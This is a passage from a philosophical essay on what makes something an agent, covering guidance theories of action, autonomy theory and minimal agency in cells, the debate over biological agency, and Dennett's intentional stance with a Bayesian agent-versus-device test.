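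A paramecium has no obvious centre either. Its nucleus regulates nearly everything in the cell, including digestion, by switching genes on and off. The parts that steer its swimming more directly, such as the membrane and the cell's internal skeleton, also handle processes that Burge does not count as action. Coordination by the whole organism is not enough to distinguish action from other behaviour, because biologists use it to define behaviour in general. The review journal Inference adopts the biologist Daniel Levitis's definition of behaviour as "the internally coordinated responses (actions or inactions) of whole living organisms" to stimuli, excluding changes that are easier to understand as development.

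These are strong objections to any search for a control centre, but they count less against the idea that the whole animal guides its actions. As Pollon acknowledges, Burge never says that a single organ must control every action, and how the organism coordinates a movement may matter more than where it does so. But Burge then has to say what kind of coordination eating involves that shivering doesn't.

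### Settling what happens and causing what happens

Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that an animal settles what its body does. Until the animal moves, it is still open whether the movement will happen, and the animal settles this by moving or staying still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with Maria Alvarez's view that the power to act is a two-way power to do something or not do it. Someone who refrains from driving her car uses that power to settle that she won't drive. This view accommodates Hornsby's examples of people who keep still on purpose. It also gives the right result for the pupil, because nobody can simply decline to let her pupils widen in the dark. She can turn towards a lamp, but then she settles where to look rather than how wide her pupils are.

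Steward's view has two problems. She accepts that animals would settle nothing if past events and the laws of nature already fixed every movement, so agents can exist only if determinism is false. It seems odd that physics should determine whether a cat's pounce on a mouse is something the cat does or merely something that happens to it. Frankfurt's view avoids this problem, because a mechanism can be ready to correct a movement even in a deterministic world. Steward also requires an agent to have some kind of subjectivity, which probably excludes the paramecium.

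Hyman thinks action requires no such extra ingredient. He defines action as causing change, so a fire acts when it burns a log, and the muscles of the iris act when they widen the pupil. On this definition, digesting is as much an action as eating. The definition leaves open which thing is acting, but ordinary usage doesn't support Burge's answer, since people say that the cat digested the mouse as readily as they say that it ate it. Hyman does think people differ from fires. In *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), he distinguishes physical, psychological, intellectual and ethical dimensions of human agency, and argues that philosophers went wrong by conflating them.

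Steward and Hyman disagree partly about the word "action". They could agree on every observable fact about the fire and the cat and still use the word differently. But Steward also makes a claim about the world, that when an animal moves itself, something happens that does not happen when a fire burns a log. Someone who uses "action" as Hyman does will still want to distinguish what the cat does from what its gut does.

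### Reflexes, breathing, habits and sleepwalking

When a doctor taps below a patient's kneecap, the leg kicks, but kicking is not something the patient does. Burge does not count the simplest reflexes even as behaviour, because they belong to parts of the body. Yet similar reflexes help keep a passenger upright on a moving bus. Pollon points out that these reflexes coordinate opposing groups of muscles, and that we normally say the animal corrected its posture. It is sensible to say that standing is something the passenger does and that the reflexes contribute to it, as the widening gullet contributes to the paramecium's eating. If so, we cannot tell whether a reflex is part of an action by looking at it in isolation.

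Breathing is a harder case. It continues through deep sleep, and the brain stem adjusts it to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, much as the eye adjusts to light. But people can take control of their breathing to speak, swim or blow out a candle. Someone absorbed in a book could hold her breath at any moment, so she is in a position to intervene, as the coasting driver is. If being in that position were enough to make a movement an action, every breath she takes while reading would be an action, even though she isn't thinking about her breathing.

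Frankfurt can reply that the driver is prepared to intervene as well as able to, whereas the reader is paying no attention to her breath. But a driving instructor with a second brake pedal is also prepared and able to intervene, even though the learner is driving. Frankfurt's remarks about the coasting driver do not distinguish guiding a movement from being ready to take it over.

The theory handles habits more easily. A practised driver changes gear without deciding to, and corrects a drift towards the kerb before she notices it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the standard theory attribute such movements to motor schemata, patterns of movement that people usually use automatically to pursue their goals. Frankfurt can count the movements as actions without mentioning goals. If a man who has changed jobs drives to his old office out of habit, his driving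 there is still an action, and he steers as skilfully as ever. Davidson can also accept this, because the man was driving on purpose, so the case does not favour guidance over intention. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that recent attempts to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions by guidance all have problems. It recommends Anscombe's approach, which it says better preserves Frankfurt's thought that actions and mere movements differ in themselves.

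A sleepwalker goes downstairs, steers round a chair and opens the front door. His whole body takes part and his movements adjust to obstacles, so he seems to meet both Burge's description and Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour. Whether he is to blame is a separate question, though it may be why people hesitate to call this action. A spider moves its own legs although nobody blames it, and the sleepwalker is likewise walking rather than being moved by something. Steward's account gives a less definite answer, because it is unclear whether the sleepwalker could have refrained or how much of his point of view remains while he sleeps.

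### Identifying the animal's guidance without circularity

These verdicts all depend on distinguishing control by the animal from control by one of its parts. The account is circular if we can only make that distinction by asking what the animal is doing.

If guiding a movement were itself an action, the theory would explain one action by another. This part of the problem has a good solution. Di Nucci says that guidance therefore has to be a passive form of control, which the coasting driver has without exercising it. Frankfurt adds that people do not guide the mechanisms that can correct their movements. When a person acts, the operation of those mechanisms is her guidance, so the theory does not need a separate agent inside her to direct them.

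The mechanism in the eye also makes corrections, so we still need to say which mechanisms count as guidance by the whole animal. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a philosophical dissertation, uses the idea of function to answer this. On its account, an agent moves itself when one of its parts causes the movement and that part has the function of producing behaviour that serves the agent's overall function. The dissertation applies this to robots and teams as well as to living things. The criterion does not mention action, so it is not openly circular, but it relies on a distinction between behaviour and other processes that is close to the one it was meant to explain. For example, a stomach also serves the whole animal, and the criterion excludes it only if digestion is not behaviour.

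Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, doubts that goal-directed movement shows that the whole organism is involved. Natural selection may have built a mechanism that makes bacteria swim towards food. That mechanism, or natural selection itself, would then cause the swimming, and the bacterium would no more cause its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. Feedback does not change this, because an engineer could program it. The argument goes too far if it means that an evolutionary explanation rules out an explanation in terms of the organism. Selection explains why bacteria have the mechanism, while a particular bacterium's condition and surroundings help to explain why it changed direction just now. But Desmond is right that correcting for a single quantity need not involve the whole organism. He proposes that an agent weighs several goals and makes a choice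 that selection has not already fixed.

Pollon comes to a related view by studying simple organisms, including the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*. He argues that these organisms move towards the best overall place for them, given several features of the environment that matter to them and often compete. Many philosophers and scientists assume, by contrast, that the simplest behaviour responds to one feature at a time.

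The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a movement belongs to the whole animal to the extent that its control draws on the rest of what the animal senses and needs. A walking spider moves its legs differently if there is a gap ahead or a predator nearby, whereas the pupil responds mainly to light, somewhat to arousal, and to little else. Researchers could test this by changing one feature of an animal's situation at a time and seeing whether the movement changes, without first deciding whether the movement was an action.

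This reply makes the boundary a matter of degree. Digestion slows when an animal is fleeing, so even the gut responds to the animal's other needs. But it has few ways of responding, whereas almost anything the animal notices can redirect its legs. Ordinary breathing falls in between, which fits people's uncertainty about whether it is an action. A sleepwalker who avoids the chair but walks barefoot into the snow has less of this control than when he is awake.

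The reply also assumes that we can say where an animal ends and what it needs. Both are fairly clear for a spider. A robot lawnmower that weighed its battery level against the length of the grass would pass the same test, if these were its own needs and not just its owner's. Some philosophers and biologists would say it has none, because it does not produce and maintain itself as a living thing does.

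## Agency as a living system's maintenance of itself

Autonomy theory, a tradition in theoretical biology and cognitive science, holds that living things have goals of their own because they constantly need to maintain themselves. A bacterium that runs out of energy eventually falls apart, because it has to keep rebuilding the parts that keep it alive, whereas a robot lawnmower with a flat battery can stand in a shed for a year and still cut grass once it is charged. The tradition grew out of work in the 1970s by Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living cell as a network of processes that produces its own components. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Varela later extended the idea to systems outside biology under the name of autonomy.

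Barandiaran and colleagues turned this idea into a definition of minimal agency. They call it minimal because they mean it to cover the simplest agents, and they expect people to meet further conditions. They start from a description they think nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

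### The three conditions

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. A cell makes the membrane that separates it from the water around it, whether or not anyone is looking. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent needs a boundary like the cell's. If an observer had to draw the boundary, that observer would need another to draw hers, and so on without end.

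The regress shows that some things must be individuals in their own right, but not that every agent must be. An engineer could draw a robot's boundary, and the regress would stop at the engineer. The better reason for the condition is its connection with norms, since a system that keeps itself going can stop existing if it fails.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its interactions with its environment. Supplying the energy is the wrong test of this, as the case of the gliding bird makes clear. Another possible test is statistical and looks for changes inside the system that reliably come before changes outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues apply this test to two people going off a cliff, one who dives into the sea and one who falls. Gravity and the air act on both bodies in the same way for almost the whole descent. The two cases differ only for a fraction of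 a second at the edge, which statistical measures would probably miss without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls. The usual measures also assume that a system's statistics stay stable over time and that its parts interact nearly linearly, which is often untrue of organisms.

Their own proposal is that an agent modulates the interaction, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, they describe the situation with three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

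- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), where p is some part of Q

In the first two equations, the agent and the environment each change at a rate that depends on the state of both, so neither has a special role. Q stands for the conditions that shape the interaction, such as whether there is ground underfoot. The third equation adds the asymmetry, because for a limited time the agent's state changes some of those conditions. The diver's muscles push her off the rock, and she goes from standing to free fall. Gravity then pulls her down, but she brought about the conditions for the fall. The same push a hundred metres inland would have produced only a hop, so what the agent achieves also depends on the parts of Q that it does not control.

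This handles the person who falls because the rock gives way, since her state did not change the conditions, but not someone whose leg jerks in a spasm at the edge, because that change comes from inside her, as it does in the dive. Barandiaran and colleagues also concede that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as another variable in it. They want a principled way to decide but do not have one.

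The normativity requirement is meant to exclude spasms. An agent's behaviour can succeed or fail by some standard, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of physics. The standard has to come from the agent's own organisation rather than from an observer. For a living thing, the basic standard is survival. Its processes run down unless certain conditions hold, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. At this level, Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. They also say that an organism "ought" to do what keeps it alive, which amounts to saying only that it needs certain things to survive. That is enough to sort its movements into helpful and unhelpful ones.

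### Five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
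| A kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas has no limits except those its container sets. Osmosis may improve the cell's sugar balance, but it would happen across any similar membrane, and the cell's organisation does not drive it. The tremor serves none of the person's needs. The kitten needs to stay warm, but it is the mother who acts by pulling it closer, just as the surgeon acts when an operation saves a patient.

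None of these cases fails only the individuality condition. Barandiaran and colleagues regard individuality as a precondition for the other two, because a norm or a source of activity has to belong to something.

### The formal statement

These conditions describe what an agent is like, but not how a system comes to be that way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a definition based on how the system is organised. A system S is an agent, for a particular coupling C with an environment E, if and only if it meets two requirements.

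1. S is an open autonomous system, which means three things.
   - S is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if isolated.
   - The processes outside S that can affect it, and that it affects in turn, make up its environment E.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which its own organisation determines, and these conditions depend on E.
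2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - To modulate C is to alter the constraints that determine the coupling, where the alteration depends on S.
   - The modulation is adaptive if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

A coupling is any ongoing exchange in which the system and its surroundings affect each other. Because the definition refers to a particular coupling, the same cell can be an agent when it swims towards food but not when water seeps through its membrane. The definition can therefore distinguish what an organism does from what happens to it, as well as agents from other things. It also avoids the circularity of definitions that use "effectors" and "agendas", because it explains "modulates" in terms of constraints and dependence.

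### From a protocell to a swimming bacterium

The simplest illustration is a protocell, a chemical precursor of living cells. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes one that runs on three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles with others of its kind into a membrane. Each turn of the cycle converts one A and one F into two As, one W and one M. The membrane holds the chemicals together and limits how fast food enters. If B yields too little M, the membrane decays faster than the cell can repair it. If food enters too quickly, the cell bursts, and if it enters too slowly, the cycle stops. Nobody had to choose these limits, which are the protocell's norms.

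Some nonliving things also help to maintain themselves. When someone heats a thin layer of liquid from below, it can form a pattern of rolling currents called Bénard cells, and the pattern keeps the molecules moving in ways that sustain it. Barandiaran gives two reasons why these currents and tornadoes are not agents. Their molecules all contribute in the same way, whereas A, B and C have different roles. They also cannot adjust the conditions they depend on, so the currents vanish when the heat stops and a tornado ends when the weather changes. A protocell whose membrane adjusted the flow of food and waste would be a borderline agent.

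A bacterium is a clearer case because it moves. Its swimming up a gradient of food is called chemotaxis, and it works as follows.

1. The cell's metabolism builds its membrane, its receptors and its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it. All of this takes energy, which the cell gets from sugar.
2. The cell swims roughly straight while its flagella turn in one direction. When they reverse, it tumbles and sets off on a new course.
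3. As it swims, its receptors respond to whether the sugar around it is becoming more or less concentrated.
4. If the concentration is rising, the flagella reverse less often and the cell keeps going. If it is falling, they reverse sooner.
5. Over many such runs the cell drifts towards more sugar, which feeds the metabolism that built the receptors and flagella.

Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium does this without access to its own position, using only a signal that grows stronger or weaker as its flagella turn. In the definition's terms, the coupling is the cell's exchange with the sugary water, and the cell modulates it by changing how often its flagella reverse. The change is adaptive because the sugar it brings helps maintain the cell.

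Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the modulation must come from the system as a whole and not from a subsystem that controls it, and the example in their table is chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. If the receptors and flagella instead worked the same way however well fed the cell was, a chemical that stimulated the receptors but had no food value would attract the cell as strongly as sugar. The swimming would usually be useful, but a separate mechanism would be producing it, much as in a reflex. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify such behaviour. Their best example is therefore clear only for bacteria whose steering depends on metabolism, which a biologist could test by starving a bacterium and watching whether it steers differently.

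### What "depends on" means

The whole definition relies on the idea that one process depends on another. Barandiaran and colleagues count a process as dependent if another supplies it with material or energy, restricts how it can unfold, or sets a condition it needs to be stable. They chose a general term so that the processes could be chemical reactions, organs, patterns of brain activity or social habits. The drawback is that the definition does not settle where an agent ends.

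The cognitive scientist Fred Cummins raised this problem with the kitten. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the philosopher Tomczyk (2024) reports his objection that if an observer treats the mother and kitten as one system, the source of the movement is inside it, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. Cummins is right if the first requirement is read literally. Every process in the mother depends on another in her, and the same holds for the kitten, so the two together form a set in which each process depends on another and enables another. By that reasoning, two bacteria that have never met would also be a single system.

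A stricter reading avoids this by requiring every process in the network to depend, directly or through others, on every other process. The kitten depends on its mother's milk, but her breathing and circulation do not depend on the kitten, so the pair is not one system. This reading fits the phrase "interdependent processes" and gives the result Barandiaran and colleagues want.

This account also has odd results. A beaver maintains its dam, and the pond behind the dam protects the beaver, so the dam might count as part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether features of the environment that an agent maintains belong to the agent, but they do not answer. According to Tomczyk, many researchers in this tradition now accept that an observer's research aims help determine which autonomous system she picks out. That is a sensible way to do research, but it weakens the claim that an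 agent defines its own boundary.

### Harmful and self-sacrificing acts

People smoke, and soldiers throw themselves on grenades. These are clear examples of actions, but they don't help keep the person alive. Animals also act in ways that shorten their lives. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers keep from mating live longer.

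The definition has some room for such cases, because an adaptive modulation only has to help maintain *some* of the system's processes. Barandiaran and colleagues say that these can include habits and a person's psychological stability, and that natural agents usually combine several levels of autonomy, such as metabolic, immune and social ones. Smoking a cigarette damages the smoker's lungs but maintains her habit, so lighting it can count as her action. But if any self-sustaining pattern can supply a norm, a defender of the definition has to explain why the brain rhythm that drives a Parkinson's tremor does not, since excluding the tremor was one of the main reasons for having a normativity condition.

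The soldier is harder to fit under the definition, because his act ends every process he consists of. A defender could say that the definition identifies which systems are agents, and that the soldier is one because of the rest of his life. That is reasonable, but the definition would then no longer sort particular movements into actions and mere happenings, as the table of cases does.

Failure raises a related problem. A fox that leaps at a hare and misses has acted, even though the leap did nothing to maintain the fox. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that agents can fail, so the requirement must be that movements of this kind normally help an agent maintain itself. But the definition gives no rule for deciding which kind a movement belongs to or what counts as normal. Tomczyk notes that it can be hard to tell a clumsy movement that is adaptive in principle from one that is simply dysfunctional.

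### Robots, programs and companies

The definition does not mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues think that being alive is sufficient for agency, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions to survive, but they leave open whether it is necessary. They are stricter about existing machines, and argue that a system is not a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising a function that an engineer has fixed. They think that what the system does should also affect whether it can carry on.

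Barandiaran explains the difference through two kinds of stability. A rock or a crystal keeps its structure without using energy, while a flame or a cell lasts only as long as energy flows through it. Robots have the rock's kind of stability, although their organisation lets them channel energy and change their surroundings. They also need people to design and maintain them, so Barandiaran does not take them as a starting point for explaining agency. The same reasoning counts against calling a language model an agent. Its files stay the same when nobody is running it, and running it does not repair or rebuild them.

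A lawnmower that drives itself back to a charging station is harder to dismiss. It can't drive without charging or charge without driving to the station, so both processes would stop if either did. When its battery runs low, it changes what it is doing, and the change keeps both processes going. If sensorimotor loops can be the processes that make up an autonomous system, as Barandiaran and colleagues allow, the lawnmower seems to satisfy the formal statement. They could reply that its designer chose the goal of staying charged. But the formal statement sets no condition on where a system came from, and the bacterium didn't choose its goals either, since they came from natural selection. They could also reply that a flat battery does not destroy the lawnmower as starvation destroys a cell, but that difference concerns the machine's body, not the two processes. To exclude the lawnmower, they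 would have to require a system to produce its own parts, and then habits and social groups would probably fail too.

In software, the most promising candidates are patterns inside a simulation. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* studies simulated grids in which each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours. It defines self-maintenance as a structure's ability to change its interactions with the rest of its environment to stay intact. Such a pattern can break up while the computer keeps running normally, so the pattern's existence is at risk even when the program's is not.

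Tomczyk argues that people together with their tools, and some groups of people, already qualify as agents, even though the combined systems are not alive. A person and a smartphone can affect each other so continuously that it makes sense to treat them as one system with a shared task. Tomczyk admits that only the human part sets the system's boundary. The pair doesn't count as interdependent on the stricter reading of the word, because the owner's heart doesn't depend on the phone.

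Groups have a better claim to being agents. The systems theorist John Mingers objected that a group does not produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this difficulty by treating communications, rather than people, as the parts of a social system, since each communication leads to others. A company fits this description fairly well. Its orders, invoices and board decisions depend on one another and would stop if separated, and the company changes its prices to stay in business. Mingers replied that Luhmann never explains how communications arise from the people who make them. This is a gap in the theory, but not clearly a reason to deny that the company is an agent, since a cell's reactions also arise from molecules that the cell did not make.

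### Does biology need the notion?

Even if the definition picks out a real class of systems, biologists may not need it. They already explain chemotaxis by its molecular mechanism and by natural selection. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency. It should treat agency as one of the causes of what happens, and there should be some explanation that cannot do without agency. The dispute is mostly about whether anything meets the second requirement.

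The philosopher Denis Walsh argues that explanations by goals have a different structure from explanations by mechanisms. In a passage that Barandiaran quotes, Walsh observes that when the starting conditions change, a constant mechanism produces a different effect, while a constant goal requires different means. A bacterium to the left of some sugar tends to move right, and one to the right of it tends to move left, but both tend to end up in the same place. On Walsh's view, we therefore have to mention the goal to explain the route. *Forces, friction and fractionation* (Buskell and Currie 2017) describes Walsh's larger aim as a radical change in our picture of life, with purposive organisms at its base.

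Sonia Sultan and colleagues made a similar case to biologists in 2022. They define agency as the capacity of living systems to take part in their own development, maintenance and function by regulating themselves in response to their conditions, and they say this implies neither intention nor consciousness. They think the concept fills gaps in conventional explanations. A part of an organism often does different things in different contexts, and in their view explaining this requires reasoning from the whole system to the part.

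DiFrisco and Gawne reject both arguments and call biological agency "an empty concept without a research program". They have several objections.

DiFrisco and Gawne's first objection concerns goals. If a goal is whatever state a system reliably reaches despite disturbances, then every animal's goal is to die. Most living things also reliably stay close to the ground, as stones do, but that isn't their goal. The same behaviour fits many possible goals, and DiFrisco and Gawne see no way to choose among them without asking what selection favoured. For example, a biologist can tell whether the frantic marsupials' behaviour is adaptive only by counting offspring. But they argue that once a biologist has used selection to identify the goal, agency has nothing left to explain.

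They also deny that sensitivity to context is a problem for mechanisms. A stem cell develops differently in different tissues because the cells around it send it different signals, and a biologist can include those signals in the mechanism. Mechanisms can also include influence from a larger scale to a smaller one. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels that in turn alter the voltage, and nobody considers the voltage an agent because of this.

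Finally, DiFrisco and Gawne say that causation by "the organism as a whole" cannot be tested. An experimenter can change an organism's temperature, one of its proteins or one of its antennae, but cannot change the whole while leaving all the parts alone. They add that the bacterium *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is available. This can be called a choice, but it is also an example of a system with more than one stable state, and so are Bénard cells, the currents that form in a heated liquid. DiFrisco and Gawne ask why the switch would show agency if those currents don't.

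These objections are effective against the claim that agency explains what mechanisms and selection together cannot. They are much weaker against autonomy theory, which DiFrisco and Gawne treat separately. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that the parts of a cell maintain one another, and object only that biologists can explain this without the word "agency". Autonomy theory can also answer the objection about the heated liquid, because the liquid's Bénard cells lack differentiated parts and do not regulate the conditions they need. The theory does not require an impossible experiment on the whole organism either, because whether a bacterium's metabolism affects its steering is a question about how some parts influence others.

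The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses the critics of a category error: they treat agency as a rival to mechanisms or selection, when it is a phenomenon to explain. Photosynthesis consists of light absorption, electron transfers and other molecular events, but biologists still find it useful to name the whole process. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will give up or which way the hare will turn. Ball thinks a theory of agency could describe how organisms in general weigh their circumstances and settle conflicts between goals. A survey from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) likewise compares agency to immunity and metabolism, and says it does not necessarily threaten standard evolutionary theory.

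Ball is right that having evolved does not make a capacity unreal. But defending agency this way means giving up the stronger claim that it explains what mechanisms and selection leave out, and Ball agrees that some advocates have claimed too much. The comparison with photosynthesis also assumes that agency is one phenomenon with shared features that a theory could describe. One of Ball's examples counts against this assumption. Ball treats a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its host much as a fox pursues a hare, with feedback between sensing and movement. But phages cannot swim, and they generally reach bacteria by drifting into them. They also have no metabolism, so autonomy theory would not count a lone phage as an agent. Talk of goals can make a collision look like a pursuit, which is the kind of mistake that worries the critics. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that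 agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

The philosopher Samir Okasha takes the more modest position that biologists may treat organisms as agents when doing so is useful. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, summarises the meanings of "agent" that Okasha distinguishes, which range from anything whose activity has an internal source to something whose activity expresses a prior intention. Desmond quotes Okasha's explanation that the comparison with an agent is useful because it captures the fact that an organism's evolved traits tend to promote its survival and reproduction. The comparison works only if the organism's parts serve a common purpose. It does not require the organism to have goals beyond what selection has produced, so the critics have little to object to, but it also does not support the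 claim that agency is a basic feature of life.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate two questions that are often conflated in this debate. One is whether a system is a candidate for having goals, and their answer resembles autonomy theory. They imagine moving the system to a random place within its normal surroundings and ask whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. A human gene could not, because it has to be in a particular place among the machinery that copies it. Most organs could not, because a surgeon would have to reconnect them. Most whole organisms and many insect colonies could, and many single cells could at least for a while. Some retrotransposons could too. These are stretches of DNA that encode the proteins that copy them to new places in the genome.

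The test is easier to apply than Barandiaran and colleagues' definition because it doesn't require tracing which processes depend on which. But it has a similar weakness, since someone has to choose what counts as normal surroundings. A chromosome fails the test if its normal surroundings are the whole cell, but passes in a limited sense if they are the nucleus alone. Bourrat and Barron accept this and regard the choice as partly arbitrary.

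They also ask whether it helps to explain something by its goals, which they treat as independent of whether it has any. Such an explanation can be shorter than an account of the mechanism, take less computation, and suggest what to look for next. It can also omit important details and lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. A biologist may therefore benefit from asking what a gene is "trying" to do, even though a gene on its own fails the test for having goals.

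## Agency as what makes goals useful for prediction

Unlike Bourrat and Barron, the philosopher Daniel Dennett sees almost no difference between having goals and being usefully explained by them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls something an intentional system if people can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. He thinks such a system has beliefs and goals, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way. He was writing about belief, but computer scientists have since built definitions of an agent on his idea.

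### Three stances

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does with a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. For example, anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if the clock is damaged.

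Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can sense, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then she predicts that it will do whatever best satisfies those wants, given those beliefs.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea with a chess-playing computer. In principle, its opponent could predict the next move by tracing currents through the circuits or following the program step by step, but the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The opponent can predict better by asking which move would be best. This rarely identifies a single move, but it narrows the options to a few.

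Both stances save work by letting us assume something about the system. In the design stance, we assume that nothing is broken, and in the intentional stance, we also assume that the system is well designed for its goals. Neither assumption concerns what the system is made of or how it came to exist, so the chess computer qualifies even though it does not maintain itself, which autonomy theory requires. Dennett does not mind whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs or "belief-analogues".

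### The lectern and the Martians

The intentional stance seems to apply to too many things. A rock stays where it is, so we could say that it wants to stay there and knows how. Dennett raises this objection himself, suggesting that the lectern he is speaking from might believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so the stance correctly predicts that the lectern will not move.

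He replies that we learn nothing new about the lectern by taking the stance toward it. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose the belief and the desire to match. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance lets us make predictions that we often could not make in any other practical way. An account of a system's goals therefore has to yield better predictions than simpler descriptions do, not just fit what the system does.

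Another objection to this reply is that what counts as practical depends on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat does not need to think of it as wanting the room warm. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who understand us as well as we understand thermostats, and who could predict every human movement from physics alone. If agency depended on the predictor needing the stance, people would not be agents from the Martians' point of view.

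Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he places an order for 500 shares. But they wouldn't see what those movements have in common with countless others, by him or by someone else, that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

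Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He prints several frames of 900 dots, in which a program has drawn black bars and then added random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the errors takes fewer, unless there are so many errors that they destroy the bars. By this standard the stockbroker's desire to buy shares is also real, because it summarises behaviour that would take far longer to describe movement by movement.

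This makes agency less dependent on the observer's intelligence, but the lectern shows that compression alone isn't enough to establish agency. "It wants to stay put" is shorter than a record of the lectern's position at every moment, but "it doesn't move" is shorter still. We have to compare the goal-based description with the best description that leaves goals out.

Dennett accepts that the thermostat passes, but barely. It has perhaps half a dozen states we could call beliefs, and little ties them to heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave it eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer other tasks, and we would have better grounds for saying its beliefs were about the room it heats. Dennett sees no point between thermostats and people where real belief begins.

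### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal and assume that it acts to achieve that goal. Every system can be described in both ways, so they ask which description makes the observed behaviour more probable. They give the two hypotheses equal probability at the start and update with Bayes' rule:

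P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In a simplified example, a robot moves through a maze that contains four balloons. The device hypothesis is that it repeats its previous move. The agent hypothesis is that it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with each equally likely to be its goal. Both hypotheses allow for mistakes, so the robot makes the predicted move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three moves with probability 1/30. The robot then makes ten moves along the shortest route to the red balloon, and two of them are turns at crossroads where it could have gone straight.

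- The device hypothesis predicts eight of the ten moves, so the probability of the whole path is 0.9⁸ × (1/30)², or about 0.0005.
- An agent heading for the red balloon would take this path with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Red was only one of four possible goals, so the agent hypothesis gives the path a quarter of that, about 0.087. The other balloons add little if they lie in other directions.
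- The probability that the robot is an agent is 0.087 / (0.087 + 0.0005), or more than 99%.

If the red balloon had been straight ahead, both hypotheses would have predicted every move. The probability of an agent would then have been only about 20%, because the agent hypothesis divides its probability among four balloons. The method deals with the lectern in the same way, by favoring a simple rule over a goal that predicts no better.

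Orseau and colleagues ran a more elaborate version on a simulated triangle moving around a grid. Each device's move depends on its previous move and whatever is directly in front, which allows more than 100 trillion rules. Each agent pursues one of four balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

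| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

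The differences are larger than they look. The gap of about 7 in the second row means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent.

These verdicts depend on three things that the observer supplies, one of which is the list of candidates. The four candidate goals did not include avoiding walls, so the method could not describe the triangle that turned at walls as wanting to avoid them. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to do so. Without that allowance, its score is 92.1 and it counts as a device. The method's only options are agent and device, so it gives the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device, although no device describes it well.

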